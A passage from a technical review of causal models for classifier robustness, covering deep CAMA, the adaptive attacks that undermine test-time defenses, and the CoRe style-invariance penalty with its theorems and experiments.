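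A valid attack is an intervention on $M$ alone, so the manipulated image is generated from the original label, the original $Z$ and a new value of $M$. Zhang, Zhang and Li exclude interventions on $Y$ because they change the right answer. If someone replaces a 3 with an 8, a classifier that now answers "8" has made no mistake. They exclude $Z$ because it is defined as the causes that nobody can change in the given application, such as genetic causes. The boundary between $Z$ and $M$ therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who has only the scanned file cannot change the handwriting, but a forger filling in a check can, so handwriting then belongs to $M$.

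This definition needs no perturbation budget. Moving a digit sideways by a quarter of the picture's width changes many pixels from black to white, which is far more than 8/255 per pixel, and is still a valid attack. But the definition does not guarantee that people still see the original label. Zhang, Zhang and Li name rotation as one of the manipulations, and a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. In the graph $Y$ is still 6, so the rotation is valid and a classifier that predicts 9 counts as wrong. A usable definition also needs a permitted range for $M$, which has to come from outside the graph, as the perturbation budget does in CausalAdv.

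### Why a classifier could survive the attack

A causal model could make a classifier robust because it is modular, meaning that each equation describes a separate mechanism and replacing one leaves the others intact. The attacker replaces the equation for $M$, but $g$ still produces the image. A classifier that has learned $g$ could therefore interpret an image with an unfamiliar value of $M$ by inferring that value.

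Suppose a picture consists of two brightness values, (0.8, 0.6) for every cow and (0.4, 0.5) for every dog, and $M$ adds the same amount $m$ to both, as a change of exposure might. With $m = -0.3$, a cow becomes (0.5, 0.3). A classifier that compares this picture with the two original patterns labels it "dog", because (0.4, 0.5) is closer. A classifier that models the effect of exposure can find the value of $m$ that best explains the picture for each animal. For a cow, $m = -0.3$ reproduces the picture exactly. For a dog, the best value is $m = -0.05$, which leaves an error of 0.15 in each brightness value, so the classifier labels the picture "cow".

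In real collections $M$ may depend on $Y$, either because the label influences it or because the two have a confounder. Zhang, Zhang and Li leave this dependence out, since an intervention on $M$ removes it, just as do(S = beach) removed the link between animal and ground in the farm and seaside pictures. After an intervention, the joint distribution therefore splits into separate factors:

$$p(x,y,z,m)=p(m)\,p(z)\,p(y)\,p_\theta(x\mid y,z,m)$$

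This argument holds when the attacker sets $m$ without regard to the label. An attacker who chooses $m$ based on the label makes a soft intervention, in which the new equation for $M$ takes $Y$ as an input. This restores the dependence between $M$ and $Y$ that do(m) removed, so the factor $p(m)$, which is the same for every class, no longer describes the distribution of $M$ in the attacked images.

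### The classifier and its test-time adaptation

Deep CAMA is a generative classifier. It models how pictures of each class arise and uses Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$, to find the most probable class $y$ for a picture $x$. Most neural networks are instead discriminative classifiers, which compute a label's probability directly from the picture.

Deep CAMA is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder estimates the hidden causes of a picture, and the decoder reconstructs the picture from them. One part of the encoder, $q(m \mid x)$, estimates the manipulation from the picture alone. The other part, $q(z \mid x, y, m)$, estimates the remaining causes from the picture, the label and the manipulation.

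For training on unmanipulated pictures, Zhang, Zhang and Li set $m$ to 0 and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,y,m=0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid y,z,m=0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z\mid x,y,m=0)}\right]$$

This is a lower bound on the log-probability of the picture and its label, and that log-probability can't be computed exactly. The bound is high when the estimated $z$ reconstructs the picture well and is also plausible under $p(z)$. If manipulated pictures are available, the trainer can add a second bound in which the encoder also infers $m$. This requires knowing which pictures are manipulated, but not how they were manipulated.

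To classify a new picture, deep CAMA draws one value of $m$ from $q(m \mid x)$. For each of the ten labels, it then draws several values of $z$ and uses them to estimate the joint probability of the picture and that label. Finally, it normalizes the ten estimates to get the probability of each label given the picture.

The last step, which the reviewers found most original, is to adapt the model at test time to manipulated pictures without labels. Since the labels are missing, the training objective adds up the bounds for every possible label. Only the network that estimates $m$ and the part of the decoder that processes $m$ change. The parts that connect $Y$ and $Z$ to the image stay fixed because, by modularity, the attack has not altered them. Keeping them fixed is justified because $p(x \mid y, z, m)$ does not change under the intervention. Zhang, Zhang and Li instead say that $p(x \mid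 y)$ does not change, which is not quite right, since the distribution of cow pictures shifts when exposures get darker.

Adaptation matters more than the paper's term for it, "fine-tuning", suggests. The bound above contains no term for $q(m \mid x)$, so a model trained only on clean images has not learned to estimate manipulations. That probably explains why, without adaptation, deep CAMA did only slightly better than an ordinary network on shifted digits.

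### Shifted digits

Zhang, Zhang and Li trained networks on MNIST, whose digits are centered, and tested them on digits moved vertically or horizontally. Ordinary networks failed on large shifts. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training set helped with vertical shifts but made the network worse on horizontal ones, and a wider network was no better. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, also got worse on horizontal shifts when they added vertical ones, but adding horizontal shifts had little effect on its performance on vertical ones.

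Deep CAMA, trained only on centered digits, classified shifted digits clearly better after adapting to unlabeled test digits shifted in the same way. Most of these experiments used half of the shifted test images for adaptation, but even 1% was enough. Adapting to vertical shifts did not change accuracy on horizontal shifts, so for manipulations the model had not seen, the benefit was mainly that adaptation did no harm.

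When the training set included shifted digits, the model could also undo a shift. Zhang, Zhang and Li had it reconstruct a shifted digit with $m$ set to 0, and the same digit appeared in the center of the picture. This is good evidence that $M$, and not $Z$ or $Y$, had captured position, at least for a manipulation as simple as a shift.

It is less clear that the split between $Z$ and $M$ made the classifier robust. Two other models with hidden variables but without this split came close to deep CAMA on vertical shifts. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) suggested giving these models the same test-time adaptation for a fairer comparison. Another reviewer guessed that an ordinary network trained on both kinds of shift might withstand both.

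The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but called the causal part of the work "somewhat decorative", because $M$ has no causes in the factorized model, so do(m = 0) is the same as conditioning on $m = 0$. Zhang, Zhang and Li point this out themselves. The meta-reviewer is right about the notation, but the causal assumptions still determine which networks to freeze during adaptation. They play a larger role in a second set of experiments, where the model receives several measured variables instead of an image.

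### When the graph is wrong

Consider a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has the flu. Recent exposure is a cause of the flu, and a high temperature is an effect. A fever-reducing medicine is a co-parent, another cause of the temperature. If $A$ stands for the causes of the label, $X$ for its effects and $C$ for the co-parents, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid a,x,c)=\frac{p(y\mid a)\,p(x\mid y,c)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid a)\,p(x\mid y',c)}$$

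If patients start taking more of the medicine, their temperatures fall, but neither factor in this formula changes. A model that has learned both factors perfectly is therefore unaffected. An ordinary network that takes exposure, temperature and medicine as one list of inputs does not have this guarantee.

Zhang, Zhang and Li tested this on 1,000 synthetic cases with five classes, ten effects and five co-parents. When they shifted the co-parents, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply and deep CAMA's dropped much less. Deep CAMA was also more robust when they shifted the effects directly, and adaptation increased its advantage without lowering accuracy on unshifted cases.

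They then gave deep CAMA a wrong graph by declaring some effects of the label to be co-parents. Accuracy fell, but deep CAMA remained more robust than the ordinary network when there were few errors. In a harsher test, they swapped effects and co-parents. With one pair swapped, the model was still competitive with the correctly specified one, but further swaps made it much less robust.

The formula shows why such errors are harmful. Suppose the doctor records two effects of the flu, temperature and cough, but wrongly classifies cough as a co-parent. The model then treats cough as unrelated to the flu and leaves out the factor $p(\text{cough} \mid y)$, so a cough by itself no longer counts as evidence of flu. The synthetic test could measure this loss because the true graph was known. With photographs, nobody can check the division into $Y$, $Z$ and $M$ in the same way.

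### FGSM and PGD attacks

On MNIST, deep CAMA trained only on clean digits was much more robust to FGSM and PGD than an ordinary network. Adaptation added another 20 to 40 points of accuracy under attack and did not change accuracy on clean digits. The two models without the split, which had nearly matched deep CAMA on shifts, did much worse under PGD.

For natural images, Zhang, Zhang and Li used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because generative classifiers of this type score below 50% when classifying all ten classes. Trained partly on noisy images, deep CAMA reached 88.85% accuracy on unattacked images, against 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network. Deep CAMA was more robust under attack, and adaptation usually added 5 to 8 points, though not against PGD with a budget of 0.2 (51/255). The meta-reviewer worried that deep CAMA's low accuracy might explain its robustness,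 since a weak classifier may be less fragile than a strong one.

These attacks also fit poorly into the definition of a valid attack. Zhang, Zhang and Li first describe adversarial perturbations as a specific type of intervention on $M$, but in their experiments section they write that FGSM and PGD are not guaranteed to be valid, because the perturbation depends on $Y$ and might change the true label. In their conclusion they add that their design excludes gradient-based attacks, which depend on both the label and the classifier under attack, and they leave these to future work.

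An attack can depend on the label without changing it. An attacker who moves every 1 to the left and every 7 to the right has to know the label, but every digit remains readable. This dependence violates the factorized distribution, in which $m$ is equally likely to take a given value for every class. A mechanism driven by $M$ also cannot represent every perturbation within a budget. On MNIST, $M$ consists of 32 numbers, which is enough to learn to shift digits, but a pixel attack can change each of 784 pixels separately.

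The dependence on the classifier is a bigger problem, because adaptation changes the classifier after the attack. In the airplane and frog test, Zhang, Zhang and Li measured accuracy on the same adversarial pictures before and after adaptation. The attacker apparently had no chance to respond to the adapted model, so the gains overstate what adaptation would achieve against an attacker who expects it.

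Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined this situation for three other defenses that learn from test pictures, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. Their attacker knows the adaptation procedure but not its random choices, so it runs the procedure, collects the resulting models, and searches for one set of perturbed pictures that fools all of them. One of the defenses, DENT, adjusts a small part of the network at test time. Under AutoAttack, it had seemed to add more than 20 points of accuracy to adversarially trained networks, but under the new attack it added less than 3. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) likewise found that none of the defenses they examined was significantly better than a fixed network, and some were worse.

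Neither group tested deep CAMA, which adapts by a different rule. The comparison is still discouraging for deep CAMA because, unlike DENT, it has no adversarially trained network to rely on. Chen and colleagues did find one procedure that withstood all their attacks, which was repeating adversarial training on each new batch of test images with new random choices.

### A hybrid with borrowed features

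Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, tried to extend deep CAMA to all of CIFAR-10. They passed each image through VGG, a pretrained convolutional network, and took the output of an intermediate layer. A generative classifier with the causes $Y$, $Z$ and $M$ then modeled both this output and the original image. The journal *Machine Learning* published the paper in December 2025.

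The borrowed features solve the accuracy problem. With features from a convolutional layer, the hybrid scores 92.5% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 70.1% on unattacked CIFAR-100 images. Features from deeper layers raise both scores slightly but make the classifier less robust.

Zhao and colleagues also redraw the graph so that $M$ depends on the label, the input and the network's parameters, as CausalAdv does for its perturbation. This describes a gradient-based attack more accurately, but their joint distribution still has the factors $p(m)\,p(z)\,p(y)$, as if $M$ were independent of the label. The graph also contains a loop, because the input and the perturbation cause each other. CausalAdv avoids this by using separate variables for the natural and the perturbed image.

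Like Zhang, Zhang and Li, they train on clean pictures with $m$ set to 0, but they describe no test-time adaptation. Their training objective contains no term for the network that estimates $m$, yet predictions rely on values sampled from it. As written, the part of the model that is supposed to represent the attack learns nothing about attacks, so any robustness the hybrid has must come from elsewhere.

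The reported robustness is very high. Accuracy under FGSM fell by less than 10 points at every budget up to 0.2. Under PGD with 30 steps, the hybrid kept more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1. Zhao and colleagues write that PGD used the $\ell_2$ norm, which leaves the size of the attack unclear:

- If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the attacks were tiny. Changing every color value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, nearly nine times the largest budget they tested.
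- If the budget limits each color value, 0.05 is almost 13/255. An accuracy above 80% would then exceed the record of 75.28%, which holds at only 8/255. Huang and colleagues note that the models competitive on RobustBench rely on adversarial training, and the hybrid uses none.

The second reading seems more likely, since plain VGG fell below 20% accuracy at budgets under 0.05. That reading also makes the result hard to believe without stronger tests. Zhao and colleagues used neither AutoAttack nor an attack designed for their classifier, and they left black-box attacks to future work.

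They attribute the robustness to better interpretability, but two of their three measures of interpretability are the size of the perturbation an attack needs and the number of steps it takes. A classifier that resists attacks will do well on both. The third measure is how much accuracy falls when the most important 30% of pixels are replaced with an average color and the classifier is retrained. A larger fall counts as more interpretable. The hybrid scores highest on this measure, at 0.74. But the most robust of the older generative classifiers scores 0.43, below plain VGG at 0.48, although VGG is far easier to attack.

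### Attacks designed for generative classifiers

That older classifier comes from *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, on which deep CAMA builds. They compared several generative classifiers with discriminative ones and found that the generative ones were generally more robust. They used VGG features to scale up to CIFAR-10, which makes their classifier a direct predecessor of the hybrid. To check for misleading gradients, they attacked substitute networks and estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs. Neither approach was more effective than ordinary gradient attacks, so they judged that the robustness was probably real, but warned that other attacks might succeed.

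Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues soon carried out such attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), targeting the version that Li and colleagues had found most robust. That version gives each class a score made up of four terms, and the standard attacks had tried to change all four at once. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term, which measures how well the hidden variables predict the label, differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone and averaged over 100 random draws of the hidden variables instead of 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

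A second, even simpler attack on the CIFAR-10 version perturbed a picture until its VGG features resembled those of a picture from another class. The classifier took only these features as input, so it gave the wrong answer. The attack succeeded every time, even against a detector meant to reject suspicious inputs.

Deep CAMA has no term that predicts the label from hidden variables, so the first attack would need a different target. The second attack is more relevant to the hybrid, which also relies on VGG features. The hybrid might have some protection because it also models the original picture, which a small perturbation barely changes. Zhao and colleagues did not try this attack. In their tests, the VGG-based classifiers of Li and colleagues also appeared fairly robust, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of this kind of classifier to under 5%.

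## CoRe: robustness as the worst loss over shifts in style

CausalAdv and deep CAMA both estimate hidden causes from single pictures, and it is unclear whether either method's estimates separate style from content. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen avoid this problem by comparing several pictures of the same object. Two photographs of one cow may differ in lighting, pose and background, but not in what makes the animal a cow. Their method, conditional variance regularization (CoRe), therefore penalizes a classifier for scoring the two photographs differently.

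CoRe dates from 2017, before the other two models, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen published the final version in *Machine Learning* in 2021. They were mainly concerned with conditions that change between training and use, such as lighting, rather than with attackers. But they define robustness much as the literature on attacks does, as the worst loss over a set of distributions, and they prove when a classifier is robust in this sense.

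### An object and its pictures

The model has five equations, written here with the same letters as before:

$$Y := k_Y(D, U_Y) \qquad ID := k_{ID}(Y, U_{ID}) \qquad C := k_C(Y, ID)$$

$$S := k_S(Y, ID, U_S) + \Delta \qquad X := k_X(C, S)$$

$D$ is the domain, the unrecorded setting in which someone took the picture, such as a farm or a seaside resort. It affects how common each class $Y$ is. It can also affect $\Delta$, an external shift in the style, in which case it confounds label and style. $ID$ identifies the individual object, for example a cow named Bella, and the researcher needs to know it for only some of the training pictures. As in deep CAMA, the class causes the image. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen consider this direction less fitting when people label finished pictures.

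Content has no noise term, so all pictures of Bella have the same content, and every difference between them, including her pose, counts as style. The researcher no longer has to list the style features but must decide which pictures to group together. If pictures were grouped by breed instead of by animal, the differences between two cows of the same breed would also count as style.

Unlike in CausalAdv, style depends on the class and the identity, so the model can represent a dataset in which most cows stand on grass.

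### A distance that counts only style

Let $F_0$ be the distribution of classes, identities and styles in the training data, and $F$ the distribution after a shift. For each object, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compare the styles before and after the shift using a Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another. Moving a style from $s$ to $\tilde s$ costs

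$$(s-\tilde s)^\top\, \Sigma_{Y,ID}^{-1}\,(s-\tilde s)$$

where $\Sigma_{Y,ID}$ is the covariance of the style among pictures of that object. With a single style feature, the cost is the squared number of standard deviations. Suppose the greenness of the ground has a standard deviation of 0.2 in pictures of Bella and 0.1 in pictures of a dog named Rex. A shift of 0.2 then costs 1 for Bella and 4 for Rex. Averaging over all objects gives $D_{style}(F_0,F)$, which defines the set of permitted distributions and the worst-case loss over it:

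$$\mathcal F_\xi=\{F : D_{style}(F_0,F)\le \xi\} \qquad R_\xi(\theta)=\sup_{F\in\mathcal F_\xi}\mathbb E_F\big[L(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]$$

The limit $R_\infty$ describes arbitrarily strong shifts in style, against which a classifier does best by relying on content alone.

Work on adversarial examples uses similar sets but measures distance between the pictures themselves. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, defined a Wasserstein ball using, for example, the squared Euclidean distance between two images, and treated examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, relate such balls to ordinary adversarial training. If the limit on changes applies to every picture separately, the trainer's problem is exactly that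 of Madry and colleagues. If it applies only to the average, the attacker is stronger, because it can make small changes to pictures that are already close to being misclassified and larger changes to the others.

When $\xi$ is large enough, the style set includes a picture of Bella moved from the meadow to the beach, which the pixel ball excludes. A picture perturbed using a network's parameters can lie well inside the pixel ball, but it belongs to the style set only if some change of style would produce the same picture.

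Unlike the distance between two images, $D_{style}$ cannot be computed directly because the style is hidden, so CoRe has to infer it from the groups.

### Penalizing differences between pictures of one object

According to the model, pictures with the same class and identity differ only in style. If a classifier gives them different scores, it must be responding to style. CoRe adds the variance of the scores within each group to the training loss:

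$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac1{n_j}\sum_{i\in G_j}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-\bar f_j\big)^2$$

Here $G_j$ is one of $m$ groups, $n_j$ is the number of pictures in it, and $\bar f_j$ is their average score. A picture whose identity is unknown forms a group of its own and adds nothing to the penalty. If every picture is in its own group, the method reduces to ordinary training.

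For example, suppose a picture consists of two numbers. The outline is 1 for a cow and -1 for a dog. The greenness of the ground runs from -1 for sand to 1 for lush grass. A classifier predicts "cow" when its score is positive. Classifier A's score is twice the outline, and classifier B's score is the outline plus twice the greenness.

| Picture (outline, greenness) | Score from A | Score from B |
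|---|---|---|
| Bella, first picture (1, 1.0) | 2 | 3.0 |
| Bella, second picture (1, 0.6) | 2 | 2.2 |
| Rex, first picture (-1, -1.0) | -2 | -3.0 |
| Rex, second picture (-1, -0.8) | -2 | -2.6 |

Both classifiers label all four pictures correctly, but B is more confident. The logistic loss for a picture with score $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for a cow and $\log(1+e^{s})$ for a dog. B's average loss is 0.068 and A's is 0.127, so ordinary training would select B over A. The variance of B's scores is 0.16 for Bella and 0.04 for Rex, so its penalty is 0.10, while A's is zero. A therefore has the lower penalized loss for any $\lambda$ above about 0.6.

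On the beach, Bella becomes (1, -1). A still gives a score of 2, but B's score drops to -1, so B classifies her as a dog. The small difference between two patches of grass was enough to reveal B's reliance on greenness, even though no training picture shows a cow on sand, because B's score changes with greenness at the same rate everywhere.

The penalty can also use the standard deviation instead of the variance, the loss instead of the score, or both. On one small set of face photographs, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found no statistically significant difference among the four versions.

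### Arbitrarily strong shifts

Theorem 1 concerns a simpler version of the model in which style affects the image linearly:

$$X := k_X(C) + WS$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is a fixed pattern of pixel changes, and the corresponding style feature determines how much of that pattern to add. Making a picture brighter by adding the same amount to every pixel fits this description. The classifier is a logistic regression for two classes, whose score is the weighted sum $x^\top\theta$. The theorem also requires that

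- the style of every object can vary in every direction around zero,
- the $q$ patterns in $W$ are linearly independent, and
- the number of grouped images is at least $q$, with a probability that approaches 1 as the collection grows. A group of five pictures counts as four grouped images, because one picture serves as the reference.

Under these conditions, ordinary training produces a classifier whose worst-case loss $R_\infty$ is infinite with probability 1. If $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the worst-case loss of the CoRe classifier approaches the lowest value any classifier of this kind can achieve, as the number of training pictures grows.

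The proof depends on whether $W^\top\theta$ is zero. If it is not, some change of style alters the score, and a large enough change makes the score of any given picture arbitrarily wrong, so the logistic loss grows without limit. Ordinary training almost never makes $W^\top\theta$ exactly zero, because the random styles in a finite collection always shift the weights slightly. An infinitely strong penalty, however, forces all pictures of an object to have the same score. The difference between two such pictures is a combination of the patterns in $W$. With enough pairs, these differences span all the patterns, so the classifier's score cannot depend on any of them. In the brightness example, the weights must therefore add up to zero, so the classifier can respond only to contrasts between pixels.

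$R_\infty$ is infinite even for a classifier whose score barely changes with style, just as it is for one that uses only style. CoRe also has an infinite $R_\infty$ at any finite $\lambda$, at least when it penalizes the variance. The variance is almost flat near zero sensitivity, so the penalty does not remove the last bit of style dependence, and the argument against ordinary training applies again. Theorem 1 therefore separates perfect invariance from everything else, but gives little indication of how much better a practical CoRe classifier will be.

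Linearity is the most restrictive condition, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call it important. The pixels that change when a digit moves sideways depend on the digit, so the move does not add a fixed pattern to the picture. The same is true of changes in pose and background. Later theory has often kept the restriction. For example, *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) represents shifts in style as additive changes confined to a few dimensions.

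The condition on variation is also easy to violate. If every picture of Bella shows equally lush grass and every picture of Rex shows equally bare sand, classifier B has a penalty of zero, so no value of $\lambda$ will penalize its use of the ground.

### Small shifts

Theorem 2 does without linear styles and logistic regression, but it holds only approximately. It requires the expected loss to change smoothly as the style shifts, with a bounded second derivative, and the variance of the style within each object's pictures to be at most a small number $\zeta$. Then

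$$R_\xi(\theta)=\mathbb E_{F_0}\big[L(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]+\sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(L(f_\theta(X),Y)\mid Y,ID\big)}\Big]+O(\max\{\xi,\zeta\})$$

The middle term is $\sqrt\xi$ times the version of the penalty that uses the standard deviation of the loss. For small shifts, the loss changes in proportion to the shift, so the variation in loss among an object's pictures indicates how much a larger shift could increase the loss. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the style may shift by two standard deviations ($\xi = 4$), the worst-case loss is about 0.10 higher than the training loss. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt\xi$ therefore makes the training objective approximate the worst-case loss.

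Bai and colleagues give a similar formula for the pixel ball, in which the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the ball's radius times the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. Their term measures sensitivity to every pixel change, whereas CoRe's measures sensitivity only to the ways pictures of the same object differ.

The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. It computes the worst shift for each object separately, as if every object had its own budget $\xi$, but $D_{style}$ limits only the average over objects. The worst distribution would therefore shift the most sensitive objects further. For two equally common objects whose losses have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.02, with $\xi=4$, the theorem gives a loss increase of 0.10, but dividing the average budget to maximize the loss gives about 0.117. The theorem should use the root mean square of the standard deviations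 instead of their mean. The formula of Bai and colleagues likewise uses a root mean square for an average budget on squared distances and a plain mean for a separate budget on each picture.

The error term is also too large as stated. The penalty is at most of order $\sqrt\zeta$, so the correction, $\sqrt\xi$ times the penalty, is at most of order $\max\{\xi,\zeta\}$, and the error could be as large as the correction. In a tighter expansion with $\xi$ fixed, the correction shrinks like $\sqrt\zeta$ and the error like $\zeta$, so the approximation is good when pictures of the same object differ little in style.

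Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen caution that larger shifts may make the neglected terms dominant and that the result assumes unlimited data. They also note that the choice of $\lambda$ is somewhat subjective, since nobody knows in advance how strong future shifts will be. They suggest raising $\lambda$ until the loss on held-out pictures begins to increase considerably.

### Eyeglasses and image quality

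In one experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to decide whether a person is wearing glasses. In the 20,000 training pictures, they compressed every photograph with glasses to a lower JPEG quality, drawn at random around a setting of 30, and left the others unchanged. One test set had the same link between quality and label. In another, they compressed only the pictures without glasses.

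An ordinary five-layer convolutional network misclassified 2% of the pictures in the first test set and 65% in the reversed one, which is worse than random guessing. The change in image quality resembles an adversarial perturbation in that people can barely see it but it makes the classifier fail. However, nobody computed it to fool the network, and any image editor can produce it.

For CoRe, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grouped photographs of the same person wearing glasses, with 5,000 grouped images in total. The error on the reversed set fell from 65% to 28%, but the error on the ordinary test set rose from 2% to 13%, because the classifier relied less on image quality, which was a useful cue there. Photographs of the same person also differ in pose, lighting and much else, so these groups do not isolate image quality. When each group instead consisted of a photograph and its recompressed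 copy, the error on the reversed set fell to 13%. Adding the same copies to ordinary training did not help, because they also showed glasses at low quality and so preserved the link between the two.

The table gives test errors in percent for this experiment, where photographs of the same person form a group, and for three others in which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen examined a link between label and style.

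| Task | Style linked to the label | Ordinary, same link | Ordinary, reversed | CoRe, same link | CoRe, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | Image quality | 2 | 65 | 13 | 28 |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 2.0 | 38.5 | 5.9 | 24.1 |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Amount of movement | 3 | 41 | 4 | 9 |
| Elephant or horse | Color | 24 | 52 | 30 | 30 |

CoRe always lowers the error when the link is reversed, but always raises it otherwise. The stick figures show the best trade-off, with only 50 pairs among 20,000 pictures, but they are synthetic and height alone identifies the adults. With elephants, the penalty removed the effect of color entirely but left an error of 30% in both tests. These experiments are evidence that the penalty works outside the theory, since none of them satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1. The classifiers are nonlinear networks, $\lambda$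 is finite, and neither JPEG compression nor movement adds a fixed pattern to a picture.

The comparison between men and women also tests whether it matters that pictures are grouped by person. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grouped all pictures of the same class, regardless of person, the penalty gave no improvement on the reversed set. Such groups mix content with style, so the penalty discourages the classifier from using either. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, support this with a causal model. They show cases where a representation that is independent of the domain within each class still fails in a new domain, and they propose matching pictures of the same object instead. When the data doesn't record which pictures show the same object, their method tries to learn the matches. On two simple image datasets, the true match was among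 its ten best candidates more than half the time.

### Perturbations computed against a classifier

Like an adversarial attack, the worst-case shift in CoRe can be chosen to exploit the weaknesses of a particular classifier, since the supremum in $R_\xi$ is over distributions for a given $\theta$. The shift can also differ from image to image. But it can only change style, and style changes would almost never produce the pixel patterns that PGD finds.

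Counting every pixel pattern as style does not solve the problem, because in Theorem 1 only zero weights ignore all patterns, and the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss would give every picture the same score. Theorem 2 extends more naturally. If style were independent noise of equal strength in every pixel, CoRe's penalty would be roughly proportional to the Euclidean norm of the loss gradient, much like the formula for the pixel ball. But real photographs of the same object do not vary in this way, so groups of them provide little information about most directions an attacker could use.

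A trainer can also put a picture and its attacked copy in one group. Kannan and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as adversarial logit pairing, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen point out that it amounts to the CoRe penalty on scores when the difference between the scores enters as a squared error. The defense did not hold up well:

- Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained this way with full knowledge of its parameters, steering each picture toward a chosen wrong label. The network classified only 0.6% of the pictures correctly.
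- Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the method may provide some robustness, especially in combination with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. A cheaper variant that pairs unaltered pictures only made it harder for gradient-based attacks to find adversarial examples, without making the network robust.

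The failure of the variant that pairs randomly chosen pictures is not a direct test of CoRe, because CoRe pairs pictures of the same object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen leave open whether a penalty like theirs is an effective defense. Their theorems give no reason to expect that it is, because the patterns in $W$ stay the same while the classifier learns to ignore them. An attacker's patterns depend on $\theta$, so once the classifier has learned to ignore one set, the attacker can compute another.

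## Graphs in which content and style are dependent

CoRe lets style depend on the object in the picture, whereas CausalAdv and deep CAMA keep style independent of whatever determines the label. Two other models also drop that independence. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) lets content cause style. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) makes style a common cause of the image and the label.

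### Content as a cause of style

The work of von Kügelgen and colleagues concerns networks that learn from pictures without labels. The trainer makes an altered copy of each picture, for example by cropping it or distorting its colors, and trains the network to give the picture and its copy similar representations. Researchers call this kind of alteration data augmentation. The model has three equations, with independent noise terms $U_C$ and $U_S$:

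$$C := f_C(U_C) \qquad S := f_S(C, U_S) \qquad X := g(C, S)$$

Content enters the equation for style, so cows can appear on grass more often than dogs do. The model assumes that the image has no noise of its own and that $g$ is invertible, so every picture determines its content and style exactly. A thumbnail too small to tell a cow from a dog would violate these assumptions.

An augmentation in this model is a counterfactual. Suppose $C$ is an animal's size and $S$ is the greenness of the ground, with $S := 0.5\,C + U_S$ because larger animals look for better pasture. A picture with $C = 1$ and $S = 0.7$ must have $U_S = 0.2$. An augmentation that shifts the greenness by a random amount $U_A$ replaces the equation with $S := 0.5\,C + U_S + U_A$. If $U_A$ is -0.4, the same animal, with the same $U_S$, stands on ground with greenness 0.3. The intervention is soft because the new greenness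 still depends on the animal's size and the original noise.

This works only if the arrow runs from content to style. If the ground influenced the animal, changing the ground would change the animal too, and the copy would no longer show the same content. The theorems, however, depend only on the joint distribution of content and style, whatever produced it, so they also cover confounders such as the farm and the resort.

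### What the augmentations leave unchanged

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define content as the part of the hidden causes that every augmentation leaves unchanged, and style as the part that an augmentation may change. The trainer therefore decides what counts as content and what counts as style by choosing the augmentations, as the researcher does in CoRe by choosing which photographs to group. If the trainer distorts colors, coat color becomes style, and the representation loses information needed to classify cattle breeds. For this reason, the paper advises particular care with medical images.

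The opposite mismatch matters more for robustness. Crops, flips and color changes never turn a meadow into a beach, so the texture of the grass survives every augmentation and counts as content. But the grass doesn't affect whether the animal is a cow. A network could satisfy the theory perfectly and still pass information about the grass to a classifier.

The main result concerns a smooth network $r$ that maps a picture to as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables, and that minimizes

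$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|r(X)-r(X')\|^2\big]-H(r(X))$$

Here $X'$ is the augmented copy and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the representations of different pictures spread out evenly. By the theorem, $r(X)$ is then an invertible function of the content alone, so it contains all of the content and none of the style. The theorem requires a smooth, invertible $g$ with a smooth inverse, and a smooth density that is positive for almost every combination of content and style. Every style variable must also have some chance of changing, and must then be able to move to any value near its old one. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly minimized loss.

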